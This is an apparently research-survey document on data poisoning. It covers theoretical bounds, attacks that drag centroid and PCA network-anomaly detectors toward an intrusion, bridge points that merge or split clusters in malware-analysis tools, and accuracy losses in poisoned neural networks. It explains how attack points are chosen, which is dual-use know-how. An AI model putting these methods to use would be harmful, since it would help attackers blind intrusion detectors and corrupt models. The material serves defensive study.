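| Kind B is spam | 100 labelled spam | 100 labelled legitimate | 100 of each |
| Kind B is legitimate | 100 labelled legitimate | 100 labelled spam | 100 of each |

The training set is the same in both cases. A learner that always classifies kind B as spam misclassifies 10% of clean mail in the second case, and one that always classifies it as legitimate misclassifies 10% in the first. Guessing at random does not provide a guarantee, and a larger sample with the same proportions would be equally ambiguous.

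This bound applies to a distribution chosen to favor the attacker, in which the labels of a rare group of inputs can't be inferred from the rest of the data. Other datasets can lose less accuracy. On the digits 1 and 7, the attacks with a 3% budget raised the error by only 2.4 percentage points.

A linear SVM can also do much worse than the bound. Its error on the filtered Enron emails rose by 33 points, about 11 times the budget. If some linear rule fitted the clean data perfectly and the training set were large enough, the error of a learner that found the linear rule with the fewest errors would rise by only about 3 points. Much of the damage on Enron may therefore come from the SVM's convex loss and the limited data rather than from a lack of information in the poisoned training set.

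### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Kearns and Li's bound is the same for easy and hard tasks. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that depends on the task. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular test input reliably. They conjectured that with a training set of N examples, no defence can protect that prediction against more than a constant multiple of N/n changes to the set. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can add and remove examples.

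If one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs n examples to learn the task is therefore not guaranteed a clean sample of that size.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three idealized tasks:

- **Pure memorization.** The labels of m different inputs are unrelated, so a learner has to see an input to know its label, and n is proportional to m. With 1,000 inputs and 50,000 training examples, each input appears about 50 times, and an attacker can erase what the data reveal about one of them with about 50 changes.
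- **Matching clusters to labels.** The learner can already sort the inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. Here n is proportional to k.
- **Normally distributed classes.** Each of k classes forms a round cloud around an unknown centre. The closer a test input is to being equally far from the two nearest centres, the more clean examples the learner requires and the fewer changes the attacker has to make.

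The limit remains a conjecture for other tasks. There is firmer support for its counterpart, that a defence can withstand a number of changes proportional to N/n. A developer can split the training set into N/n parts, train one model on each, and have the models vote, so that each added or removed example affects only one vote. With 50,000 examples and n = 500, there are 100 models, so if nearly all of them classify an input correctly, an attacker has to corrupt almost 50 of them to change the result.

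Making the learner more data-efficient should therefore make this defence stronger. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on automatically altered copies of the images, which lets a model learn more from each image. At similar accuracy, the defence could provably withstand twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on a set of traffic signs. These results show only that one defence improved on real images, and they do not test whether a better one exists.

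The conjecture is difficult to apply to a particular dataset because n is usually unknown and the constant factor is unspecified. It also concerns one test input at a time, while an indiscriminate attacker must cause errors on many inputs with the same budget. Suya and colleagues argue that it can therefore overstate the power of indiscriminate attacks that only add data. They suggest that separation and spread may be related to n, which would fit the proof for normally distributed classes, but nobody has derived such a relationship for real data.

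## How are anomaly detectors and clustering poisoned?

Many anomaly detectors and clustering algorithms learn without labels, unlike the models in the previous sections. An anomaly detector trains on data that its owner assumes to be normal and flags anything too different from it. A clustering algorithm groups similar examples. Security teams use both on data that attackers can easily add to, such as network traffic and malware collected from the internet.

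Without labels, researchers must measure the damage by something other than a drop in accuracy. A poisoned detector can miss attacks or raise false alarms. False alarms would suit an indiscriminate attacker best, since they make the detector unusable. However, most research on poisoned detectors studies an attacker who wants one particular intrusion to go unnoticed later. This is closer to a targeted attack, although it works by corrupting the detector's overall model of normal data.

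For clustering, researchers count the pairs of genuine examples that the attack separated or brought together. If the groups {A, B} and {C, D} merge, four of the six pairs have changed.

### Dragging the centre of a detector

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analysed one of the simplest detectors. The detector stores the average c of its n training points and a fixed radius r, and flags any new point x with ‖x − c‖ > r. Because normal traffic changes over time, it also updates c with every point it accepts.

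The attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion that lies outside this sphere. The attacker knows the detector and the training data but can only send new points. The detector ignores any point outside the sphere, so the attacker's best choice is to place each point at the edge, in the direction of the intrusion. This moves the centre, and the sphere with it, slightly that way. The attacker then places the next point at the new edge, and continues until the sphere contains the intrusion. No point can pull the centre from further away than r, so a single extreme point can't do the damage here that it could do to a regression line.

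The number of points needed depends on how the detector updates its average. If it averages all the data it has ever seen, each new point counts for less than the one before, and i poisoned points move the centre by at most r × ln(1 + i/n). If it keeps a fixed window of n points and drops an old one for each new one, every poisoned point moves the centre by r/n, for a total of r × i/n. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the attacker needs about this many:

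| Shift of the centre, in radii | Growing average | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A growing average makes large shifts impractical for an attacker, but it also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the traffic, which defeats the purpose of updating the detector. It offers little protection against small shifts, which may be all an attacker needs. In Kloft and Laskov's tests on web traffic, typical intrusions of every kind lay less than 0.18 radii outside the sphere.

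Kloft and Laskov also tried different rules for dropping old points from the window. Dropping a random point gives the same average shift as the formula above. If the rule drops the point nearest to the new one, poisoned points placed close together would keep replacing each other. The attacker can get around this by calculating, for each existing point, the most damaging position where a new point would still replace it, and then using the most damaging of these.

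In simulations with 100 training points, the shift under this rule still grew in proportion to the number of poisoned points, and it grew faster when the data had more features. A rough volume argument explains the faster growth. If n points divide a d-dimensional sphere into equal cells, each cell's radius is about n^(−1/d) times the sphere's. With 100 points, that is 10% of the sphere's radius in two dimensions and 95% in 100 dimensions, so the attacker can replace a point with one much further out when there are more dimensions.

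### Limiting the attacker's share and the false alarms

These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. In practice, normal traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Let λ be the attacker's share of the new points and D the current shift in radii. With a fixed window, an average new point pushes the centre outward by λ/n and pulls it back by (1 − λ)D/n. The two balance when

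D = λ/(1 − λ)

The right-hand side is the poisoning budget ε, so the centre's expected shift, measured in radii, cannot exceed ε however long the attack lasts. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.053 radii in expectation.

This limit assumes that the detector accepts all normal points. As the sphere moves, some normal points may fall outside it, and the detector then rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a second safeguard, in which the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating if the false-alarm rate exceeds a threshold α. For normal data spread symmetrically around the centre, the largest expected shift then becomes (ε + α)/(1 − α). With ε at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.055 radii, only slightly above the earlier limit.

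In a preprint of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) tested the theory on 2,950 genuine web requests and 69 intrusions of 20 kinds. The detector compared requests by their three-byte sequences. An attacker who controlled all new data needed to send at most 35% as many points as the detector had started with. When normal traffic was mixed in, the formula predicted that the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the new data, depending on the intrusion. In a simulation of one intrusion with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

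Whether these shares protect a server depends on how busy it is. An attacker would have to send a huge number of requests to make up 10% of a popular site's traffic, but on a quiet site it might take only a few an hour. The attacker also has to turn each calculated point into a real request. Kloft and Laskov did this by joining pieces of genuine requests and hiding the result in a part of the message that servers should ignore, but such requests can become long enough to stand out.

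The false-alarm limit is less useful against an attacker who only wants to cause disruption. Such an attacker could push the false-alarm rate over the limit to stop the detector from updating, and the detector would then become less accurate as normal traffic changed.

### Rotating a network monitor

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) attacks a detector that monitors a whole network. The data came from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 hubs, where the monitor recorded the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these 54 numbers vary most, and the detector uses the top four as the normal pattern. It then measures the residual, which is how much of each new reading this pattern doesn't explain, and raises an alarm when the residual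 is large.

The attacker in this study plans to flood one route through the network with traffic. During the week before, the attacker sends junk traffic of widely varying volume along the same route. PCA bases its model of normal traffic on the largest variations in the data, so the junk shifts the model towards that route, and much of the flood then fits the model as normal traffic.

For example, suppose a network has two links whose traffic varies independently, with a standard deviation of 3 on link 1 and 1 on link 2, and the detector keeps only the direction of greatest variance. It keeps link 1, so a flood of 10 units on link 2 leaves a residual of 10. The attacker then adds random junk traffic with a standard deviation of 4 to link 2. This raises the variance there from 1 to 17, above link 1's variance of 9, so the detector keeps link 2 instead. It now misses the flood, which leaves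 no residual, and may raise false alarms because ordinary changes on link 1 look abnormal.

On Abilene, the detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. The most effective attack added more junk when the link was already busy:

| Junk traffic on the poisoned route | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% more traffic on average, for one week | about 8% |
| 10% more traffic on average, for one week | 24% |
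| Rising by 5% a week, for three weeks | 50% |

The researchers call the last version a Boiling Frog attack. Each week, the detector retrains on traffic that may include the previous week's junk, so it becomes more tolerant of slightly larger amounts of junk. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared attacks in which the junk grew by 1% to 15% a week. Within a few weeks, faster growth greatly increased the share of floods the detector missed, while slower growth took many weeks but was harder to notice.

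These percentages are not comparable with ε because they measure extra traffic on the links of one route, and that traffic can alter many of the week's 2,016 readings. The attacker also has to control the hub where the route begins, which is much more access than an outsider has.

Keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector. A follow-up, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), replaced PCA with a method less influenced by extreme readings. Nelson found that 10% extra traffic greatly reduced the original detector's ability to separate floods from normal traffic, but only slightly reduced the new detector's.

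All of these attacks aim at later evasion. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) describes the work as a targeted attack on the detector's integrity. In 2008 the researchers listed poisoning that raises the false-alarm rate as future work. Their results show that an attacker can distort a PCA detector with moderate amounts of traffic, but they do not measure how unusable an attacker could make it.

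### Neural detectors and contaminated training data

Many newer detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, and flag inputs that the network reconstructs badly. PCA is the linear version of this idea, so autoencoders might share its weakness, since a network trained on poisoned data could learn to reconstruct attacks too. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested this on autoencoders that monitor industrial control systems and retrain as new data arrive, and found them fairly robust. The result may not carry over to web traffic or malware, because readings from industrial equipment follow tight physical patterns.

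Contaminated data can also distort the alarm threshold, even if the network learns nothing wrong. Suppose an owner sets the threshold so that the most abnormal 1% of the training data raises an alarm. If 2% of the training data are attacks, and the detector ranks every attack above every normal example, the threshold falls in the middle of the attacks. The detector will then miss about half of similar attacks in future. If 10% of the training data are attacks, it will miss about 90%. The owner could correct the threshold if they knew the level of contamination, but a poisoner has no reason to reveal it.

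### Building bridges between clusters

*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) studied single-linkage clustering, which is common in computer security. The algorithm starts with every example in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their nearest members. The mergers form a tree, which the user cuts at a chosen distance to get the final clusters. Two examples end up in the same cluster if a chain of examples connects them with no step longer than the chosen distance.

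The attack exploits the fact that a chain can be very thin. Suppose two clusters of 500 examples are 10 units apart and the cut-off is 6. One poisoned point halfway between them leaves two gaps of 5, so the clusters merge. Adding just 0.1% to the data has then put 250,000 of the 499,500 pairs of examples in the same cluster when they were previously in separate ones. With a gap of 20, the attacker needs three points. The number of points needed depends on the width of the gap, not on the size of the clusters.

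Dutrisac and Skillicorn had already proposed such bridges in 2008. Biggio and colleagues added a fast way to place them. If the algorithm finds k clusters, it has cut k − 1 links near the top of the tree, and the midpoints of those links are the only positions the attacker considers. The attacker adds one point at a time and can choose among the candidates in three ways:

- It can try each candidate, run the clustering again and keep the most damaging one.
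- It can assume that each candidate would merge its two neighbouring clusters, and calculate the damage without running the clustering again.
- It can give every example a probability of belonging to each cluster, based on the density of the data. This favours bridges between large clusters that may take several points to complete.

The researchers assumed that the attacker knows all the data and the algorithm. They also gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. After each poisoned point was added, the algorithm could choose the cut-off that kept the groups closest to the original ones, which a real user would not know. The measured damage is therefore the least the poison could do under any cut-off the test allowed.

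Because of this choice, the attack mostly split clusters in the experiments instead of merging them. The algorithm has to use a shorter cut-off to undo a bridge, and the shorter cut-off also breaks up genuine clusters.

| Data | Genuine examples | Poisoned share, λ | Clusters before | Clusters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curved shapes | 80 | 20% | 4 | 7–14 |
| Malware, by network traffic | 475 | 5% | about 9 | 20–25 |
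| Handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s | 990 | 1% | 3 | 100 |

On the digits, two poisoned images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to push the number of clusters to 100, the maximum the test allowed. The attack broke each digit's cluster into about 34 pieces, but the pieces hardly ever mixed different digits. An analyst could still see that the images in one piece belonged together, so the result was still somewhat useful despite the large number of clusters. The digits had been unusually easy to group before the attack because the researchers had kept only images close to the average for each digit.

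Adding random points did not affect the clustering of the digits or the malware, because the algorithm put each random point in its own cluster. The images have so many pixels that a random one is almost never close to any other image. The bridging images looked like blends of two digits.

The researchers used a similar idea in a targeted attack, which moved 100 images of 3s towards the nearest 6s to hide them in the cluster of 6s. It worked best when each image could move a moderate distance. When the images could move further, some of the 3s that had bridged the gap between the clusters moved all the way to the 6s, and the gap opened again.

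### Poisoning a malware-analysis tool

A year later, *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that analysts use to group malware by behaviour. Malheur runs each program in an isolated environment and records which kinds of system events occur. In the attacked configuration, each feature showed whether one kind of event was present or absent, and Malheur then scaled each program's feature vector to length 1.

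The attacker cannot average two such lists to get a midpoint, and the poison must still be working malware or analysts might not collect it. The researchers therefore started with the program that had fewer events and added events from the other until the result was about equally far from both. Adding events leaves the original malicious code intact. Sometimes the bridge failed because the new program was further from both original programs than they were from each other.

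The cut-off was set on half of the data before the other half was poisoned. With 3,131 programs collected up to 2009, Malheur found about 40 clusters in the clean half. Adding 2% poison, roughly 30 programs, reduced these to five, and 5% left everything in a single cluster, which is useless to an analyst. The bridges merged clusters here because the cut-off came from separate data, whereas in the 2013 experiments the changing cut-off had mostly split them.

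The attack was weaker on 657 programs from five malware families prominent in 2013. It never merged all the clusters, and eventually more poison did no further damage because the remaining bridges were too long. Biggio and colleagues suggest that these data had too few features for the attacker to exploit. That explanation is doubtful, since these data had 78 features and the data on which the attack was stronger had only 85.

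Even so, the damage was larger than they report. They read a final distance of 250 between the old and new clusterings as 250 changed pairs. In their formula, the distance is the square root of twice the number of changed pairs, so a distance of 250 means that about 31,000 of the 54,000 pairs changed, or 58%.

### Other algorithms and less knowledgeable attackers

Single linkage is an easy target because the distance between two clusters depends on only two points. Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2013 that algorithms based on averages, such as k-means, might be more robust, but they did not test any. The k-means algorithm looks for k centres that minimize the total squared distance from each example to its nearest centre. In a cluster of 500 examples, one poisoned point halfway to the next cluster would barely move the centre.

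But averages give little protection if the attacker can use extreme values. Suppose a user asks for two clusters from 50 examples at 0 and 50 at 10, and the attacker adds a single point at 70. Grouping that point with the examples at 10 gives a total squared distance to the cluster centers of about 3,530. Giving it its own cluster and merging all the genuine examples reduces the total to 2,500, so the best solution no longer separates the two groups. As with regression, the protection comes from limiting the allowed values.

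Cinà (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, notes that most attacks on clustering assume perfect knowledge of the data and the algorithm, and develops one for an attacker who can only query the system. This attacker cannot use the tree to find the gaps between clusters, and has to find useful changes by submitting data and observing the resulting groups. The Malheur attacker knew both the other programs in the collection and the cut-off. Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker who did not know the cut-off could assume a shorter one and build the bridges from more closely spaced points, which would require more poison.

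## How much accuracy do neural networks lose?

With a poisoning budget of 3%, the strongest published attack lowers the accuracy of image-classifying neural networks by about 6 to 14 percentage points. Older attacks usually lower it by less than half a point.

Early studies are hard to compare because many used small subsets of the data and made different assumptions about the attacker. In 2022, Lu and colleagues therefore ran several attacks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets and retrained every victim model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. In 2023, Lu and colleagues added an attack called Gradient Canceling, which tries to make the victim learn a bad model chosen in advance. They also added the TinyImageNet dataset, which has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points at ε = 3%. A dash means they report no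 result.

| Attack | Logistic regression, MNIST | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, MNIST | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clean accuracy (%)* | *92.35* | *98.04* | *99.13* | *69.44* | *94.95* | *66.65* |
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.16 | – |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | – | – | – |
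| Improved min-max | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | – | – | – |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | – | – | – |
| MetaPoison | – | – | – | 1.13 | 2.05 | – |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 4.29 | 5.54 | 4.42 |
| Gradient matching | 3.33 | 2.82 | 2.01 | – | 6.01 | 5.53 |
| Gradient Canceling | 22.97 | 6.10 | 9.55 | – | 13.73 | 13.22 |

Label flips made the convolutional network misclassify one more of the 10,000 MNIST test images than it did without poisoning, a drop in accuracy of 0.01 percentage points. The back-gradient attack ran for 2,153 hours and lowered the network's accuracy by 0.09 points, or nine images. The min-max attack slightly raised its accuracy.

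Some of the small drops in accuracy are large relative to the original error. TGDA lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 1.11 points, which more than doubled its error, from 0.87% to 1.98%. Gradient Canceling raised ResNet-18's error from about 5% to 19%.

Lu and colleagues also tried label flips with a budget of 100%, and the two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. This is puzzling if they used the same flipping rule as in their main test, which changes each label y to 10 − y. Adding a flipped copy of every image would then produce as many 3s labelled 7 as 3s labelled 3, so training would not favor the correct label. The small loss would make sense if the wrong labels were spread over many classes, because the correct label would still be the most common one for each digit.

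### The effect of training-set size

The back-gradient attack had looked stronger in its original tests, which used far less data. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) trained a network with ten hidden neurons on 100 emails. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data (ε ≈ 18%), the network's error rose to as much as 25%, compared with 30% for two linear models. In a similar test on malware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

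When logistic regression was trained on 1,000 MNIST images, 60 poisoned images (ε = 6%) almost doubled its error. The researchers then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, using 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images (ε = 1%) barely changed the network's error but raised that of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. So a small training set doesn't make every network easy to poison, although ten poisoned images is also very few.

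Lu and colleagues used images of the digits 1 and 7 to test how training set size affects poisoning. They kept the poisoning budget at 3%, varied the number of training images, and ran both the back-gradient attack and the 2012 gradient attack on SVMs. Both attacks did less damage as the training set grew, even though the number of poisoned images grew in proportion.

One likely reason is that a small training set, like the 100 images in the 2012 experiments, leaves many directions in which no clean image counteracts the poisoned ones. With 10,000 clean images, the attacker can add 300 poisoned ones, but the clean images cover most of the directions in which real digits vary.

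This protection should level off once the clean data cover a direction well, because adding data at a fixed budget then strengthens the clean and poisoned influences equally. The label-flipping attack ALFA fits this pattern only partly, since larger training sets weakened it against SVMs with curved boundaries but not against linear ones.

The attacks may also find less effective poisoned points as the dataset grows. Both attacks in the size experiment optimize poisoned points one at a time, which is manageable for a few points but much harder for hundreds. The experiment shows that these two attacks weaken on larger datasets, but the best possible attack might not.

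### The gap between poisoning and overwriting weights

Lu and colleagues compared poisoning with parameter corruption, which edits a trained model's weights directly. They measured the size of each change relative to the original weights.

| Model, MNIST | Change in weights from TGDA poison | Accuracy drop | Drop from a direct edit of size 0.5 | Drop from a direct edit of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
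| Logistic regression | 2.45 | 2.79 | 22.55 | 70.87 |
| Fully connected network | 0.55 | 1.50 | 20.03 | 66.90 |
| Convolutional network | 0.74 | 1.11 | 24.78 | 86.15 |

TGDA's poison changed the weights more than the smaller direct edit did, but it lowered accuracy far less. Even small changes to the weights can be very harmful without careful design. Random changes of size 0.1 lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 27.13 points. A poisoner has to produce a harmful change through training, which also fits the clean data.

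Gradient Canceling closed part of the gap. The table compares its damage with that of the target model, which was made by editing parameters directly. The reachability threshold τ is the two-class estimate of the poisoning budget needed to make training settle at the target model.

| Model | Target's accuracy drop | Drop at ε = 3% | At ε = 10% | At ε = 100% | At ε = τ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
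| Fully connected network, MNIST | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 248% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 129% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 108% |

With a 3% budget, the attack achieved between 30% and 63% of the target's damage to these networks. The small budget explains most of the remaining gap, since the attack came within about two points of every target when the budget equalled τ. However, an attacker who must supply more data than the victim already has is unlikely to succeed in practice.

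The choice of target also limits these results. The attack is designed to reproduce a model that is only 20 to 25 points less accurate than the clean one, so a larger budget is unlikely to do much more damage than that. Lu and colleagues could have chosen worse targets, but those would have had higher thresholds. Halving the target weights raised the accuracy drop at 3% poison from 6.10 to 9.29 points for the fully connected network and from 9.55 to 12.03 for the convolutional one, so the figures in the table are not the most damage that 3% poison can do.

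### What clipping and filtering take back

As they did for logistic regression, Lu and colleagues measured how much damage to the MNIST networks remained after clipping the poison to the range of the clean images and after applying the Sever filter.

| Accuracy drop at ε = 3% | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped poison | 6.10 | 9.55 |
| Unclipped poison, after Sever | 3.22 | 5.55 |
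| Clipped poison | 3.25 | 5.87 |
| Clipped poison, after Sever | 2.26 | 4.36 |

Clipping removed between 39% and 47% of the damage. Removing a similar share on ResNet-18 would shrink the 13.73-point drop to about 7 or 8 points, but Lu and colleagues report results with clipping only for MNIST. They also made Sever's task easier by setting it to remove exactly as many examples as the attacker had added, a number that a real developer would not know.

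The defence that takes a vote among 1,200 separately trained models reduced accuracy more than the attack did. With 0.8% poison, Gradient Canceling lowered the undefended convolutional network's accuracy by 2.77 points. The defence reduced that drop to 1.66 points, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean data from 99.13% to 95.53%.

The attacker in these experiments also knows the victim's architecture and training data. Poison made for the wrong model can be nearly useless. Lu and colleagues' TGDA poison lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points when it was made for logistic regression, and by 0.62 points when it was made for the fully connected network. Muñoz-González and colleagues had also found that their poison for logistic regression had no effect on a convolutional network.

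### Newer attacks and the largest tests

The improved version of TGDA that Liao and colleagues published in 2026 lowered a fully connected MNIST network's accuracy by 3.99 points at a budget of 3%. This drop is smaller than the one unclipped Gradient Canceling caused on a similar network, but larger than the 3.25 points from the clipped version.

*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) built poisoned MNIST images from gradients that would harm the network. The poison caused substantial accuracy losses that remained after five passes through the training data. In some versions of the attack, though, accuracy recovered sharply at the third pass and ended close to its level without poisoning. Five passes is a short training run, so these losses are not comparable with those of networks that Lu and colleagues trained to convergence.

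Neither attack has superseded Gradient Canceling's results on larger models. The largest end-to-end test among these studies is still the 2023 attack on ResNet-34, a network with roughly 21 million weights, using TinyImageNet's 100,000 training images, about one-thirteenth as many as in the full ImageNet dataset. Liao and colleagues ran their curvature method on BERT, a language model with over 100 million weights, but they used it there only to clean noisy data.

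### Poisoning a model built on pre-trained features

Many developers take a network that has already learned general features, freeze it, and train only a final linear layer for their own task. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attacker can still do damage when the frozen network is trustworthy and only the last layer's training data is poisoned.

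The researchers tested two cases, both with CIFAR-10 as the final task. In one, a ResNet-18 had learned its features from the CIFAR-10 images without their labels. They call this fine-tuning, although the term usually means updating the pre-trained weights as well. In the other, a form of transfer learning, a ResNet-50 had learned its features from ImageNet.

The last layer is a linear model, so Gradient Canceling could reach its target almost exactly if the attacker could choose the features directly. For the ResNet-18, 3% poisoned features lowered accuracy by 36.61 points, compared with 36.71 for the target. But an attacker normally has to submit images, and must find ones that the frozen network converts into the right features.

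Without limits on pixel values, the attack found such images, but they looked like noise, and their values were about 100 times larger than normal for the ResNet-18 and 290 times larger for the ResNet-50. Clipping the pixels and penalizing differences from real images removed most of the damage.

They then tried to find normal-looking images in stages, with a method called feature matching:

1. Edit the last layer's weights to create a bad target.
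2. Find poisoned features whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at that target.
3. For each poisoned feature vector, choose the clean image whose features are closest to it.
4. Adjust the image's pixels to bring its features closer, while penalizing changes to the image. Keep its original label.

The table gives the accuracy drops at a budget of 3%, or 1,500 poisoned images.

| Attack | ResNet-18, features from CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, features from ImageNet |
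|---|---|---|
| *Clean accuracy (%)* | *89.71* | *93.03* |
| TGDA, no limits | 4.28 | 5.19 |
| TGDA, with limits | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| Gradient Canceling, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient Canceling, with limits | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, abnormal images removed | – | 7.21 |

Removing the 181 of 1,500 poisoned images that had abnormally large pixel values eliminated two-thirds of the 21.53-point drop in accuracy. A weaker penalty on changes to the images raised the drop to 33.45 points, but the same cleaning reduced it to 6.65 points. The realistic damage in both cases is therefore about 6 or 7 points.

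Every attack in the table did more damage in the transfer case. Lu and colleagues suggest that the difference between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 makes the last layer easier to poison. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the ResNet-50 also differs in architecture and pre-training method and has four times as many features. The result shows that features that give higher clean accuracy are not necessarily safer. This qualifies the earlier finding that better features protected linear models separating trucks from ships.

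### Graph networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. It combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so an attacker can poison it by adding or removing links. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, treated this as a two-level optimisation problem. They differentiated through the network's training to find the link changes that would most reduce its overall accuracy.

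The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that changing 5% of the links in Citeseer, a citation dataset, raised a graph neural network's misclassification rate to over 30%. Such networks commonly misclassify more than a quarter of Citeseer's nodes on clean data, so accuracy fell by much less than 30 percentage points.

Even so, the attacker has an advantage here that it lacks with images. The nodes to be classified are usually part of the same graph the network trains on, so changing a link can corrupt both the training and the test inputs. The attacker can also alter 5% of the existing links, which requires more access than adding 5% new images to a dataset.

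The original attack is greedy: it makes each change final before searching for the next. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) introduced a version called Meta-PGD, which temporarily allows fractional links and adjusts them all by gradient ascent, so it can reverse early choices that turn out to be poor.

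## Why do deep networks trained on large datasets lose so little?

With a 3% poisoning budget, flipping labels lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point, and the strongest published attack still leaves it at about 81%. A linear spam filter loses more than 30 points at the same budget. Most of the evidence about this difference comes from experiments with random labelling errors, which are common in large datasets. These experiments show how much bad data a network can be trained on and remain accurate when the errors are random, but attackers choose their bad data deliberately.

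### Random errors cancel out

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added many randomly labelled ones. With 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, about 11 of every 101 images of a digit have the correct label, and about 10 have each wrong label. A convolutional network trained on this data still classified 91% of clean test images correctly, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, classified about 40% correctly. Larger networks were also more robust on photographs.

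| Data | Random labels per guaranteed label | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | Convolutional, 4 layers | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet, 101 layers | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | ResNet, 18 layers | 70% (correct class among five guesses) |

For one image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output scores is p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Averaged over random labels, every entry of y is 1/10. The random labels therefore push the predictions towards equal probabilities without favouring any wrong digit, and the few extra correct labels make the correct digit the most probable.

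Networks train on small batches, so this cancellation is imperfect. With 100 random labels for every label guaranteed to be correct, a batch of 128 images contains just over one guaranteed label on average. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made a network more robust. When they replaced the random labels with their exact average, which simulates an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

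The network also needs enough correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images when each came with 10 random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Above those amounts, more data helped little.

Networks can also tolerate errors that are not uniform. Rolnick and colleagues used 20 noisy labels for every label guaranteed to be correct, and biased the errors towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. Damage also depended on the images themselves. On CIFAR-10, randomly labelled images from a different dataset did about half as much damage as randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, and white noise did almost none.

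Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, repeated this kind of test with newer models and larger datasets. They gave a share of the images a random wrong label and trained for longer as the noise increased, to keep the amount of correct supervision constant. The table gives test accuracy by the ratio of wrong to correct labels.

| Data | No wrong labels | 10% | 100% |
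|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 95.1% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 77.3% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 62.3% | 62.5% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 64.5% | 63.4% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.8% |

On the full ImageNet dataset of 1.28 million images, accuracy did not fall even when half of the labels were wrong. It rose slightly, which Peng and Jin attribute to the extra training, but they report that the network was also robust to wrong labels when the amount of computation was fixed. They attribute this robustness to the large amount of correct information in the dataset.

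That conclusion is only partly supported. The full dataset has about as many images per class as the two subsets but far more classes, so the wrong labels are spread much more thinly. When half the labels are wrong, each wrong class gets about 5.6% of an image's labels with ten classes and 0.05% with 1,000. Neither the size of the dataset nor the number of classes explains why the 100-class subset lost more accuracy than the 10-class one.

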